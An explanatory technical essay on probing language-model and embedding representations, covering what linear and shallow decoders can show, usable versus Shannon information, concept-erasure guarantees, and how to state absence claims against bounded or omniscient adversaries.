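# Probing internal representations under a bounded adversary: what linear and shallow decoders can and cannot guarantee

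## What a probe is and what its success or failure shows

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. In a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, a layer can produce several thousand activations for every word, none of them labeled. Inspecting them directly will not show whether they reflect, for example, that "love" is a noun in a given sentence or that a woman signed a letter. Researchers usually find out by probing. They train a second, much smaller model to predict some property of the input from the activations alone, then count how often it gets the answer right.

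A *representation* is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input, or an embedding that someone shares in place of the input. The *attribute* is the property of interest, such as part of speech, gender, or whether a statement is true. A *decoder* is any function that predicts the attribute from the representation, and a *probe* is a decoder fitted to labelled examples without changing the network. A *decoder class* is the set of decoders under consideration, such as all linear ones.

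### Training and scoring

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes the general procedure. Let $f$ be a network already trained on its own task, and let $f_l(x)$ be its representation of the input $x$ at layer $l$. The researcher freezes the weights of $f$, runs it on inputs that people have already labelled with an attribute $z$, and stores the pairs $(f_l(x), z)$. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs and scores it on the held-out rest, because a flexible enough model can memorize its training examples.

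The most common probe is linear. For a representation $h$ it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. For each possible value of the attribute, it takes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. Training picks $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the true label. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, which isn't guaranteed for a probe with a hidden layer.

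*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how well probes can predict a word's part of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated by hand for grammar, with 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences. On sentences outside the training set, a linear probe predicted the right tag for 97.2% of words, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did so for 97.3%.

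An accuracy of 97.2% means little until we know what a decoder could score without the representation. The minimum baseline is the score from always predicting the most common tag. With two equally common values, that baseline is 50%. *It's How You Ask* (2026) has such a case. Its probes read the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and predict whether the name signed under a text is associated with women or with men. The activations are averaged over each text. Under five-fold cross-validation (train on four fifths of the data, test on the last fifth, rotate), accuracy peaked at 71.7% at layer 5, so the name's gender is readable there, though weakly. The same kind of probe distinguished two gender-associated styles of wording with 98.8% accuracy.

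### Where probes came from

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation network. Alain and Bengio introduced the name that year in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe on the input pixels got 99% of held-out images wrong; the error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block. They also found that the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

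### Presence claims and absence claims

People use probes to support two kinds of claim. A presence claim is that the decoder class can read the attribute from the representation, meaning that at least one decoder in the class beats the best constant prediction. An absence claim is that no decoder in the class does.

One decoder that works on fresh data is enough to prove a presence claim, because it shows that the attribute is readable. It does not matter how researchers found the decoder or how many others failed first, as long as they did not choose it by its score on the test data. On 1,000 held-out examples split evenly between two values, a decoder that guesses at random will score within about 3 points of 50% in 95% of trials, so a score of 71.7% would be unlikely to come from chance. The claim applies only to the kind of data that the examples came from.

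An absence claim covers every decoder in the class, including those nobody has tried. A single failure shows only that one decoder failed with a particular training set and settings. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so with plenty of data, one linear probe's failure is decent evidence that others would fail too, but it is not evidence about decoders with a hidden layer.

Some early papers inferred too much from a probe's failure. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema that took low accuracy to suggest that the information was not represented in the hidden state. In 2017, Adi and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion but hedged it, saying the information was not encoded, or at least not in a useful way. They were right to hedge, because low accuracy alone does not show that the information is absent. The same problem arises in decoding brain scans. *Multi-Voxel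 Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* warns that a failure to decode something from a brain region may come from the way the region lays the information out rather than from its absence.

A linear probe can fail to decode information that a model's activations contain, as happened with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on move lists from the game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues probed the model in 2023. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose piece it is and whose turn it is can work out its colour, but this takes an exclusive-or (black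 if "mine" and black to move, or "yours" and white to move), which no linear function of the two facts can compute.

Sometimes reading information from a model's activations takes a stronger decoder rather than a better label. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tried several decoders on the same activations. In one test, the task was to name the first letter of a word, and the model was the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The first decoder was the model's own output layer, applied early, and the second added a rescaling and a shift for each layer. Both had the right letter among their ten best guesses 8.1% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a network with one hidden layer. The same network trained on shuffled labels reached 34.6%, so its capacity to memorise does not account for the gap. With only the first two decoders, it would have seemed reasonable to conclude that the activations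 did not contain the letter. In five of the 72 combinations of task and model, every decoder Nadaf tried failed, which does not show that a stronger decoder would fail too.

A decoder can show that an attribute is present in a network's activations, but as Belinkov stresses, this does not show that the network uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example from trials in which a model picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of those trials, 37 times the chance rate.

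### Why Shannon information does not settle the matter

It is tempting to escape all this by asking a question that mentions no decoder: how much information about the attribute does the representation contain? Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, has an exact answer. The entropy $H(A)$ of an attribute $A$ measures how uncertain one is about it before seeing anything, in bits; a fair coin has one bit. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation $R$. The difference is the mutual information:

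$$I(A;R) = H(A) - H(A \mid R).$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property. For English part of speech, with 16 tags, they estimated the entropy of the tag at 3.61 bits. Their best probe, given vectors from BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 bits, so the vectors hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag, up to sampling error.

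A probe's cross-entropy equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a non-negative penalty for the probe's own mistakes. It therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the representation, and a bad probe can only make that information look smaller than it is. The Turkish results of Pimentel and colleagues show how this can mislead. Their probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag when reading BERT, but only 0.23 when reading fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Yet BERT must hold at least as much information about the tag as fastText if, as they assume, each BERT vector is unique to its word and sentence, because the BERT vector then determines the word, which determines the fastText vector. BERT's apparent shortfall therefore came from the probe and its finite training data, even though they had trained 50 networks for each estimate and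 kept the best.

That argument rests on the data processing inequality, by which computation cannot add Shannon information. If a computation produces $R$ from an input $X$ alone, then $I(A;R) \le I(A;X)$, because anything $R$ reveals about $A$ must come through $X$. If the computation can in principle be inverted, however intricate it is, the inequality also applies to the step from $R$ back to $X$, so $I(A;R) = I(A;X)$ and no information about $A$ is lost.

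This makes Shannon information a poor guide to what a network does. Alain and Bengio note that whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, which the pixels already contain. They print a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but people can recognize the lion only in the picture. In ResNet-50, information about the object cannot increase from layer to layer, yet the linear probe's error falls from 99% to 31%. The layers put the information in a form that a simple decoder can read, and mutual information does not measure that change.

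The name probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct runs into the same thing. At layer 0, where each word still has its fixed starting vector, it scored at chance. Yet the network computes layer 5 from those starting vectors, and at layer 5 the probe works. The gender of the name cannot have been missing at layer 0. (Averaging over the text may have blurred it, but then the averaging lost it and not the network.)

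*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard language model of the kind behind today's chatbots, with randomly initialised weights and ordinary gradient training, gives any two different prompts different activations at the last word, with probability one. The researchers also compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no identical activations in any model or layer they tested. Using the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The paper concludes that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing."

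One of Nadaf's five unreadable cases was the first letter of a word in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the hidden-layer probe beat its shuffled-label control by only 2 points. The activations still contain the letter, because they identify the prompt and the prompt contains the word. The probe, which trained on four fifths of 86 words, did not learn to decode it.

The theorem has practical limits. It treats activations as exact numbers, but in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the closest two prompts were only 0.001 apart, so noise could make one prompt's vector look like the other's. It also doesn't cover vectors that somebody has edited to remove an attribute. For an unmodified language model, though, we know without any experiment that the representation contains as much information about any attribute as the prompt does. Asking whether the information is there becomes useful once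 we specify the decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds a measure on that idea, called usable information, which counts only what a given class of decoders can extract. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which in Shannon's terms contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does.

### Two reasons to ask

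The question comes up in two settings, and they pull in different directions.

One use of a probe is to find out what a network represents. For this purpose, a decoder can be too strong. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so the probe's success is little evidence about the network. This is the main argument for linear probes, and brain researchers have made it too. *Decoding the Brain* quotes the view that linearly decodable information is "explicit" because a single neuron receiving the pattern could read it in one step. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that if the aim is to estimate information, the best-performing probe is always the right one, however complex.

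In the other setting, somebody wants to hide an attribute from whoever receives the representation. A company might want to predict people's occupations from their biographies without relying on gender. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) examines this situation with 396,347 biographies and 28 occupations. Or a company might store a language model's activations because it assumes they are safer to keep than the text, although if Nikolaou and colleagues are right, storing them is in effect storing what the user typed. In this setting, any decoder that recovers the attribute shows that the hiding has failed, even if the decoder is too powerful to be informative about the network. The party doing the hiding needs an absence claim, which no number of failed probes can prove. How much it has to rule out depends on the recipient. A bounded adversary has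 limited decoders, data and computation, while an omniscient one knows the true joint distribution of representation and attribute and can use the best possible decoder.

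## Stating the claim: attribute, data, access and allowed decoders

The claim that an embedding "does not reveal gender" is testable only if it specifies whose embeddings it covers, which vector is used, and who is trying to read it. Security researchers specify such details in advance with a threat model, which describes an adversary's goals and resources.

### What to specify

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share embeddings of chest X-rays instead of the images. Recipients are supposed to use the embeddings to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospitals want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past invasive treatment. The attacker might be a participating hospital that knows which of its own patients have tubes and trains a decoder on their embeddings to infer which other patients have them.

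Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, consider an attacker who has copied text embeddings from a database and wants to recover the original text. The attacker can send other texts to the same commercial embedding service to collect pairs of text and embedding for training.

| | X-ray embeddings | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | chest tube or none | the whole text |
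| Data | chest X-rays, split by patient | 800 texts of 60–80 characters in each of five categories |
| Vector | image embedding, edited before release | text embedding, unedited |
| Decoders | any kind, though the proof covers only linear ones | one system of two networks with 220 million parameters each |
| Labelled examples | some of the released embeddings | about 8.8 million web passages |
| Training computation | no stated limit | about 62 hours on five GPUs |
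| Side information | the diagnosis, in one of two scenarios | none |
| Decoder chosen after seeing the final vectors | yes | yes |

The 62-hour figure is for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Against that model, the attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Elaasar and Lopes limit their conclusions to this one attack and note that they did not measure how often it recovers sensitive attributes. A vague entry in the table would do little harm to a presence claim, which needs only one working attack, but an absence claim needs every row filled in correctly, and most rows are easy to get wrong.

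A probing claim needs to specify its attribute precisely. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A probe that seems to decode "the answer" from the activations may be decoding the answer the model will finally give, or only the one it is about to mention. These are different attributes, so a probe's accuracy on one does not establish its accuracy on the other. For activations just before the reasoning starts, the paper reports no improvement on held-out data "among the tested readers", which leaves open the possibility that another decoder might succeed.

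The data matter because a guarantee can hold on one sample and fail on another. He et al. use LEACE, an existing editing method that stops linear decoders from beating a constant prediction, but the guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the edit. A linear probe trained and scored on those data will perform at chance by construction, so the result is not evidence about new patients. The choice of vector also matters. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that probing results are sensitive to labelling and to where in the text the activations come from. A claim about a final-layer vector averaged over a text doesn't cover the vectors of individual words.

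The word "nonlinear" is too vague to define a class of decoders. Some editing methods map the representation into a much larger set of features, called a kernel feature space, and remove the attribute linearly there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that this protects only against linear decoders in that space. A decoder that uses nonlinear patterns in the same features may still recover the attribute.

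A claim that an attribute is absent should also let the adversary choose a decoder after the features are fixed, because whoever receives a vector can normally examine it before choosing. Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one kind of decoder, which predicts from the labels of training examples, weighted by distance. They then attacked the features with a small neural network, which reached an AUC of 0.857. This means the network ranked a random example with the attribute above a random example without it 85.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

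### Usable information

Xu and colleagues define usable information as follows. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of decoders. Given a representation $x$, a decoder $f$ outputs a probability $f[x](y)$ for each value $y$ of the attribute. Given no representation, written $\varnothing$, it outputs fixed probabilities $f[\varnothing](y)$. Then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big],$$

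$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The quantity $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest expected log loss that the class can reach with the representation. The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is how much lower this is than the lowest expected log loss the class can reach without the representation. Usable information is never negative, because the class must let a decoder ignore its input and always make any one of the predictions it could make for some input. Linear decoders can ignore their input by setting their weights to zero.

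Suppose an embedding consists of a single number, and that the data contain equally many women and men.

| Value of the embedding | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% |

Without the embedding, the uncertainty about gender is one bit. It remains one bit for linear decoders given the embedding, because the average is zero in both groups and any slope that improves predictions at one end worsens them equally at the other. The best linear decoder therefore gives everyone a probability of 50%, and the usable information is zero. Squaring the embedding's single number gives 1 for 80% of women and 20% of men, and 0 for everyone else. A linear decoder can then give "woman" a probability of 80% at 1 and 20% at 0, which reduces its loss to 0.72 bits and raises the usable information to 0.28 bits.

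Shannon's mutual information is 0.28 bits both before and after the squaring, as the data processing inequality requires. Usable information can violate that inequality, as Xu and colleagues intended. If $X$ is their encrypted message, $t(X)$ the decrypted text and $\mathcal V$ a class of language-processing functions, then $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$ is close to zero and $I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)$ is larger, because the functions in $\mathcal V$ cannot decrypt the message themselves.

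If $\mathcal V$ contains all functions, usable information becomes Shannon information, and the difference between the encrypted and the decrypted message disappears again. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore treat the choice of $\mathcal V$ as a hypothesis about how a network encodes an attribute. Enlarging the class never raises $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$. An absence claim for one class therefore also covers every smaller class inside it, provided all these classes can make the same constant predictions, but it does not cover decoders outside the class.

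If the recipient already has side information $S$, such as the diagnosis, the relevant quantity is what the representation adds to it. Hewitt and colleagues define this as $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid S)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid S,X)$. They estimate it by training one probe on $S$ alone and another on $S$ and $X$ together, then taking the difference. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a similar baseline, a floor that marks how well one could predict the target from restricted information.

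All these definitions use the true distribution, which nobody has. With $N$ labelled examples one can compute $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$, the same difference with averages over the sample in place of expectations. Xu and colleagues prove that if every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)-\hat I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)\big|\le 4\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G_{\mathcal V})+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

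Here $\mathcal G_{\mathcal V}$ is the set of log-probability functions that the decoders produce, and $\mathfrak R_N$ is its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well these functions can fit noise in the form of $N$ random plus and minus signs. For linear decoders with bounded weights, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. For a network big enough to memorise the sample, it stays large, which makes the bound useless.

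The bound is loose even for simple classes. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence, and decoders that never give any outcome a probability below 1%, the last term alone is 0.36 bits, over a third of the 1 bit of uncertainty about a balanced binary attribute. With a million examples, it falls to 0.036 bits. The bound is still useful because it covers every decoder in the class at once, as an absence claim requires.

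It assumes that someone has found the lowest loss in the class. That is safe for linear decoders, but training a network with a hidden layer may stop at a worse solution, which makes $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ too small and the absence claim look stronger than it is. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* describes probes that failed to train, and treats these as decoder failures that are not evidence about what the activations contain. A useful check is to report both the lowest training loss in the class, which tends to be below the true $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$, and the held-out loss of the fitted decoder, which tends to be above it.

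### Guardedness and the choice of score

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses this measure to define when an attribute is hidden. An edit $h$ $\varepsilon$-guards the representation against the class $\mathcal V$ if $I_{\mathcal V}(h(X)\to Y)<\varepsilon$. If the usable information is zero, the edit guards the representation, with no $\varepsilon$ needed, and no decoder in the class beats the best constant prediction. The paper also defines an empirical version for finite datasets, but leaves open how much it guarantees about the population.

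*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the editing method, extends the definition from log loss to any set of loss functions. A representation guards an attribute if, for every loss in the set, no decoder in the class has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. The paper calls this baseline the trivially attainable loss. Linear guardedness is the case of linear decoders and all convex losses, and it holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector.

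Accuracy is not a convex loss, so linear guardedness does not keep it at chance. The one-number embedding is linearly guarded because women and men have the same mean. But the linear decoder that predicts "woman" when the value is above 0.5 is right for 40% of women and 90% of men, or 65% overall. Ravfogel et al. give a more extreme case for $\varepsilon$-guardedness. A decoder that always gives the correct value a probability just over one half has perfect accuracy, but its log loss is barely below that of guessing. They therefore define a separate guardedness based on how much the representation raises the best accuracy that decoders in the class can reach. He et al. make the same point about AUC. A claim should name its score as well as its decoders, and log loss is not enough if the only concern is whether an attacker guesses right.

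### An adversary that knows the distribution

For a balanced binary attribute, an omniscient adversary maximizes its accuracy by picking the group in which the representation it sees is more common. This rule is the Bayes-optimal decoder.

Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the distributions of the representation in the two groups. Their total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_1)=\tfrac12\sum_x|p_0(x)-p_1(x)|,$$

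with an integral in place of the sum for continuous vectors. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At each $x$ the optimal decoder collects the larger of the two probabilities, and the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. Its accuracy is therefore

$$\tfrac12\sum_x\max\big(p_0(x),p_1(x)\big)=\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_1)}{2}.$$

For the one-number embedding, the distance is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.6+0.3)=0.6$, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. A decoder reaches this accuracy by guessing "woman" at −1 and 1 and "man" at 0. Linear decoders could extract no usable information from the same embedding.

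If the groups differ in size, the formula gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses balanced accuracy to limit discrimination. It cites the result that for any yes-or-no classifier that uses the representation, whatever its purpose or training, the share of people who get a "yes" cannot differ between the groups by more than the total variation distance.

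Any decoder that beats chance gives a lower bound on the distance. The probe read the gender of a signed name from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 71.7% accuracy, so the distance between the two groups' averaged activations is at least 0.43, up to sampling error. Claiming that the attribute is absent requires an upper bound, which is much harder to get. Jovanović and colleagues note that the two densities that define the optimal decoder are intractable to compute for a neural network's output.

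Researchers often train an adversary to approximate the optimal one. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), for instance, does this by gradient descent. Jovanović and colleagues had already objected to earlier work of this kind, arguing that without a limit on how far the trained adversary falls short of the optimal one, its failure to recover the attribute doesn't guarantee that other decoders will fail. The objection seems right to me in general, though it doesn't apply when someone can bound the shortfall.

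### Three limits on an adversary

A bounded adversary's decoders, labelled examples and computation are limited separately, so an adversary can be tightly limited in one and unlimited in another.

Usable information restricts only the class of decoders. It is defined by the best decoder in that class under the true distribution, as if the party had unlimited data and a perfect search. Hewitt and colleagues state that it does not measure how many examples a probe needs. Neither more data nor more computation would lower a linear decoder's log loss on the one-number embedding.

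Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) limit the data as well in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*. Their finite adversary has a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units and a sample of $n$ labelled examples. They assume the adversary can find the network with the lowest loss on that sample, which ordinary training does not guarantee, so the adversary's computation is in effect unlimited. They compare the adversary's loss with the lowest loss that any function could reach.

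A decoder that is flexible enough and trains without trouble can still fail because it has too few examples. Nadaf trained 1,272 probes with 1,024 hidden units for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Of these, 591 ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of training examples, but only 165 of those 591 did so for at least half of the test examples. The other 426 had memorised their training data, and their failure doesn't show how the same network would perform with more words to learn from.

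Limited computation is a separate obstacle. Suppose a vector contains a person's gender, encrypted with a public key and some added randomness. Anyone can use the public key to produce as many labelled examples as they like and train any kind of network on them. If the encryption is secure, they will still do no better than guessing in any feasible amount of time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) describes the same effect for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence. The output of a strong generator looks random to any polynomial-time observer without the seed, whatever class of functions the observer uses. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist.

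Usable information does not account for how hard a decoder is to find. Decryption is quick with the secret key, so a moderately sized network with the key built into its weights could read the gender perfectly. If $\mathcal V$ includes that network, the usable information is a full bit, even though nobody without the key could find the network. Because $\mathcal V$ specifies only which decoders a party could run, a claim about which ones the party could find needs a separate limit on computation.

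### One vague sentence, three claims

Take the sentence "gender has been removed from the embedding", and suppose the embedding is an edited BERT vector of a short biography, in a dataset that records each person's gender and has equally many women and men. The most modest precise version is about linear decoders:

> On new biographies from the same source, no linear decoder predicts recorded gender from the edited vector with a log loss more than 0.01 bits below that of the best constant prediction.

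The evidence for this is mostly a calculation that compares the mean vectors of women and men and uses a bound, such as that of Xu and colleagues, to allow for the finite sample. A held-out test is still worthwhile. When Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to edit BERT vectors of biographies, linear decoders predicted gender at most 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common value. Some usable information remained on held-out data, so the protection did not fully carry over.

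A stronger version widens the class:

> For new biographies from the same source, no network with one hidden layer of up to 100 rectified linear units lowers the log loss by more than 0.01 bits.

This includes the linear claim, because two such units can reproduce any linear score. Equal means are no longer enough, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier nonlinear editing methods give only limited guarantees of complete erasure. A proof would need a limit on the size of the weights, a large sample, and some assurance that training had found the best network. Most experiments can show only that certain decoders, trained on a stated number of examples for a stated time, did not beat the baseline. Nadaf reports the unreadable cases this way, giving the network's size and training time.

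The strongest version drops the class altogether:

> For new biographies from the same source, no function of the edited vector lowers the log loss by more than 0.01 bits, whatever data and computation went into finding it.

This means that the mutual information between the vector and gender is at most 0.01 bits. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise uses mutual information to define protection against an arbitrarily strong adversary. At this strength, a low log-loss gain does limit accuracy, and no decoder could guess gender correctly more than 56% of the time. Evidence for this claim has to come from assumptions about the distribution or from the way the vector is made. Jovanović and colleagues, for example, allow their encoder only a finite number of possible outputs, which lets them bound every decoder's accuracy by counting how many people from each group receive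 each output.

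## Choosing a decoder class and checking a positive result

A successful decoder can mislead someone who wants to learn what a network represents, because the decoder may have computed the attribute itself. With Othello-GPT, for example, researchers recovered the colour of each piece using probes with a hidden layer, and Nanda and colleagues later trained linear probes to read "mine" and "yours". The network apparently tracks whether a piece is "mine" or "yours" rather than its colour, and the earlier probes' hidden layer combined that with whose turn it was to get the colour.

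### Linear, shallow and unrestricted decoders

The argument for linear probes is that they can compute very little on their own. Each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its input activations, so the next layer can directly use anything a linear probe can decode. A linear probe also gives a direction in activation space. Researchers can push the activations along that direction to test whether the network's output changes, which they cannot learn from the probe's accuracy alone.

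A similar argument supports probes with one hidden layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every layer contains a network with one hidden layer, so the next layer could use attributes that only such a probe can read. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues turned this into a rule in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), which says that a probe used to measure how much a component of a network could extract from its input should have the same architecture as that component. The rule permits very large probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, these hidden layers have 14,336 units each, and a probe of that size can memorise a great deal.

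Unrestricted decoders are useful for measuring how much Shannon information a representation holds, but measuring this for a language model's unmodified activations doesn't require an experiment. A decoder strong enough to reconstruct the prompt and then analyse it would do equally well on any network, trained or untrained, that gives different prompts different activations.

### The linear representation hypothesis

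How much a linear probe misses depends on how networks store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a network encodes information in linear subspaces of its activations, which are lines, planes or higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin. Two rival views are that individual neurons carry the information and that it may lie in any curved arrangement. Many researchers use "linear" more narrowly, to mean that each concept has a single direction and that the position along it gives the concept's strength.

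The hypothesis has a good deal of support, including the linear probes of Othello-GPT. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer example called the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a language model represents there. The map comes mostly from Jacobians, the derivatives that measure how small changes in the activations affect later computation. The lens is not trained on labelled examples of the concepts, so memorised labels cannot explain its success. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier linear lenses, though they present the work as preliminary.

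Some features are not represented along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. Models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found numbers arranged along a helix.

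A circle is a weaker counterexample than it seems. It lies in a plane, so it fits the definition that Sutter and colleagues use, though not the narrower one. A linear probe can still identify the day of the week, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. Within that plane, the probe fails only for groupings that alternate around the circle, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday against Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday.

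*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) reports a clearer exception. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat their input. Some of these networks stored the item at each position at its own order of magnitude rather than in its own direction, so no linear subspace contained one item without the others.

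A 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, contains an even simpler case. The network is a small classifier that detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it contains a question or mentions a country. Linear probes on the 64 activations of one hidden layer reach an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the features. The linear probe for "country" gets 0.49, no better than guessing, while a probe with one hidden layer gets 0.99.

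The classifier stores "country" along the same direction as "food". A text's position along this direction is positive if it mentions food and negative if it doesn't. The position is close to zero if the text mentions a country, and far from zero on either side if it doesn't. The one-number embedding had the same pattern, and squaring the position works again here, predicting "country" with an AUC of 0.98.

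Getting from the gap between the two probes to this description takes some searching. None of the 63 logical combinations of two other features (AND, OR and exclusive-or for every pair of the other seven) matched "country" on more than 51.2% of texts. The length of the activation vector did better, with an AUC of 0.79. A quadratic function of eight summary coordinates reached 0.97, and nearly all of that came from a single axis close to the food direction. Widening the decoder class in small steps is more informative than going straight to a hidden layer, because the smallest class that closes the gap also describes the encoding.

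A network from a puzzle can't show how often ordinary training produces such features, but training against linear probes does seem to produce them. A follow-up experiment trained a network to classify all eight features while hiding "country" from a linear adversary. The linear probe's AUC for "country" fell to 0.52, while a probe with a hidden layer still reached 0.97.

### A linear probe can fit random labels

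With thousands of activations per example, even a linear probe has enough freedom to fit nonsense. Take $n$ representations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with $d$ activations each, and toss a coin to give each one a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A linear probe gets every label right if it can solve

$$w\cdot x_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

These are $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant $b$. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to dimension $d$), the equations are independent whenever $n\le d+1$, so a solution exists for every labelling.

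Llama-3.1-8B has $d=4{,}096$ activations per token at each layer. A linear probe can therefore perfectly fit random labels on 2,000 examples, and on as many as $d+1=4{,}097$. Thomas Cover showed in a 1965 paper that a linear classifier can still separate $2(d+1)$ randomly labelled points, here 8,194, with probability one half.

A perfect training score on 2,000 examples is thus no evidence about the attribute. Held-out data help because the probe cannot predict coin-toss labels for new examples, so its accuracy falls to about 50%. They help less when the new examples resemble the training examples, which is common in language data. Two sentences may come from the same document, for example, or the same word may appear in both sets. A probe can then score well by relying on what it saw in training.

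### Random tags, code lengths and baselines

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how far this kind of recognition can take a probe. For part of speech, the procedure is as follows:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random.
2. Give the word that tag wherever it appears, whatever the sentence. "Love" might count as a preposition throughout.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these tags, with the same settings, and score it on held-out sentences.
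4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo cannot have learned to encode the random tags during training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Shuffling the labels separately for every occurrence would not measure this memorisation, because a word's tag in the training data would then not help predict its tag in a new sentence.

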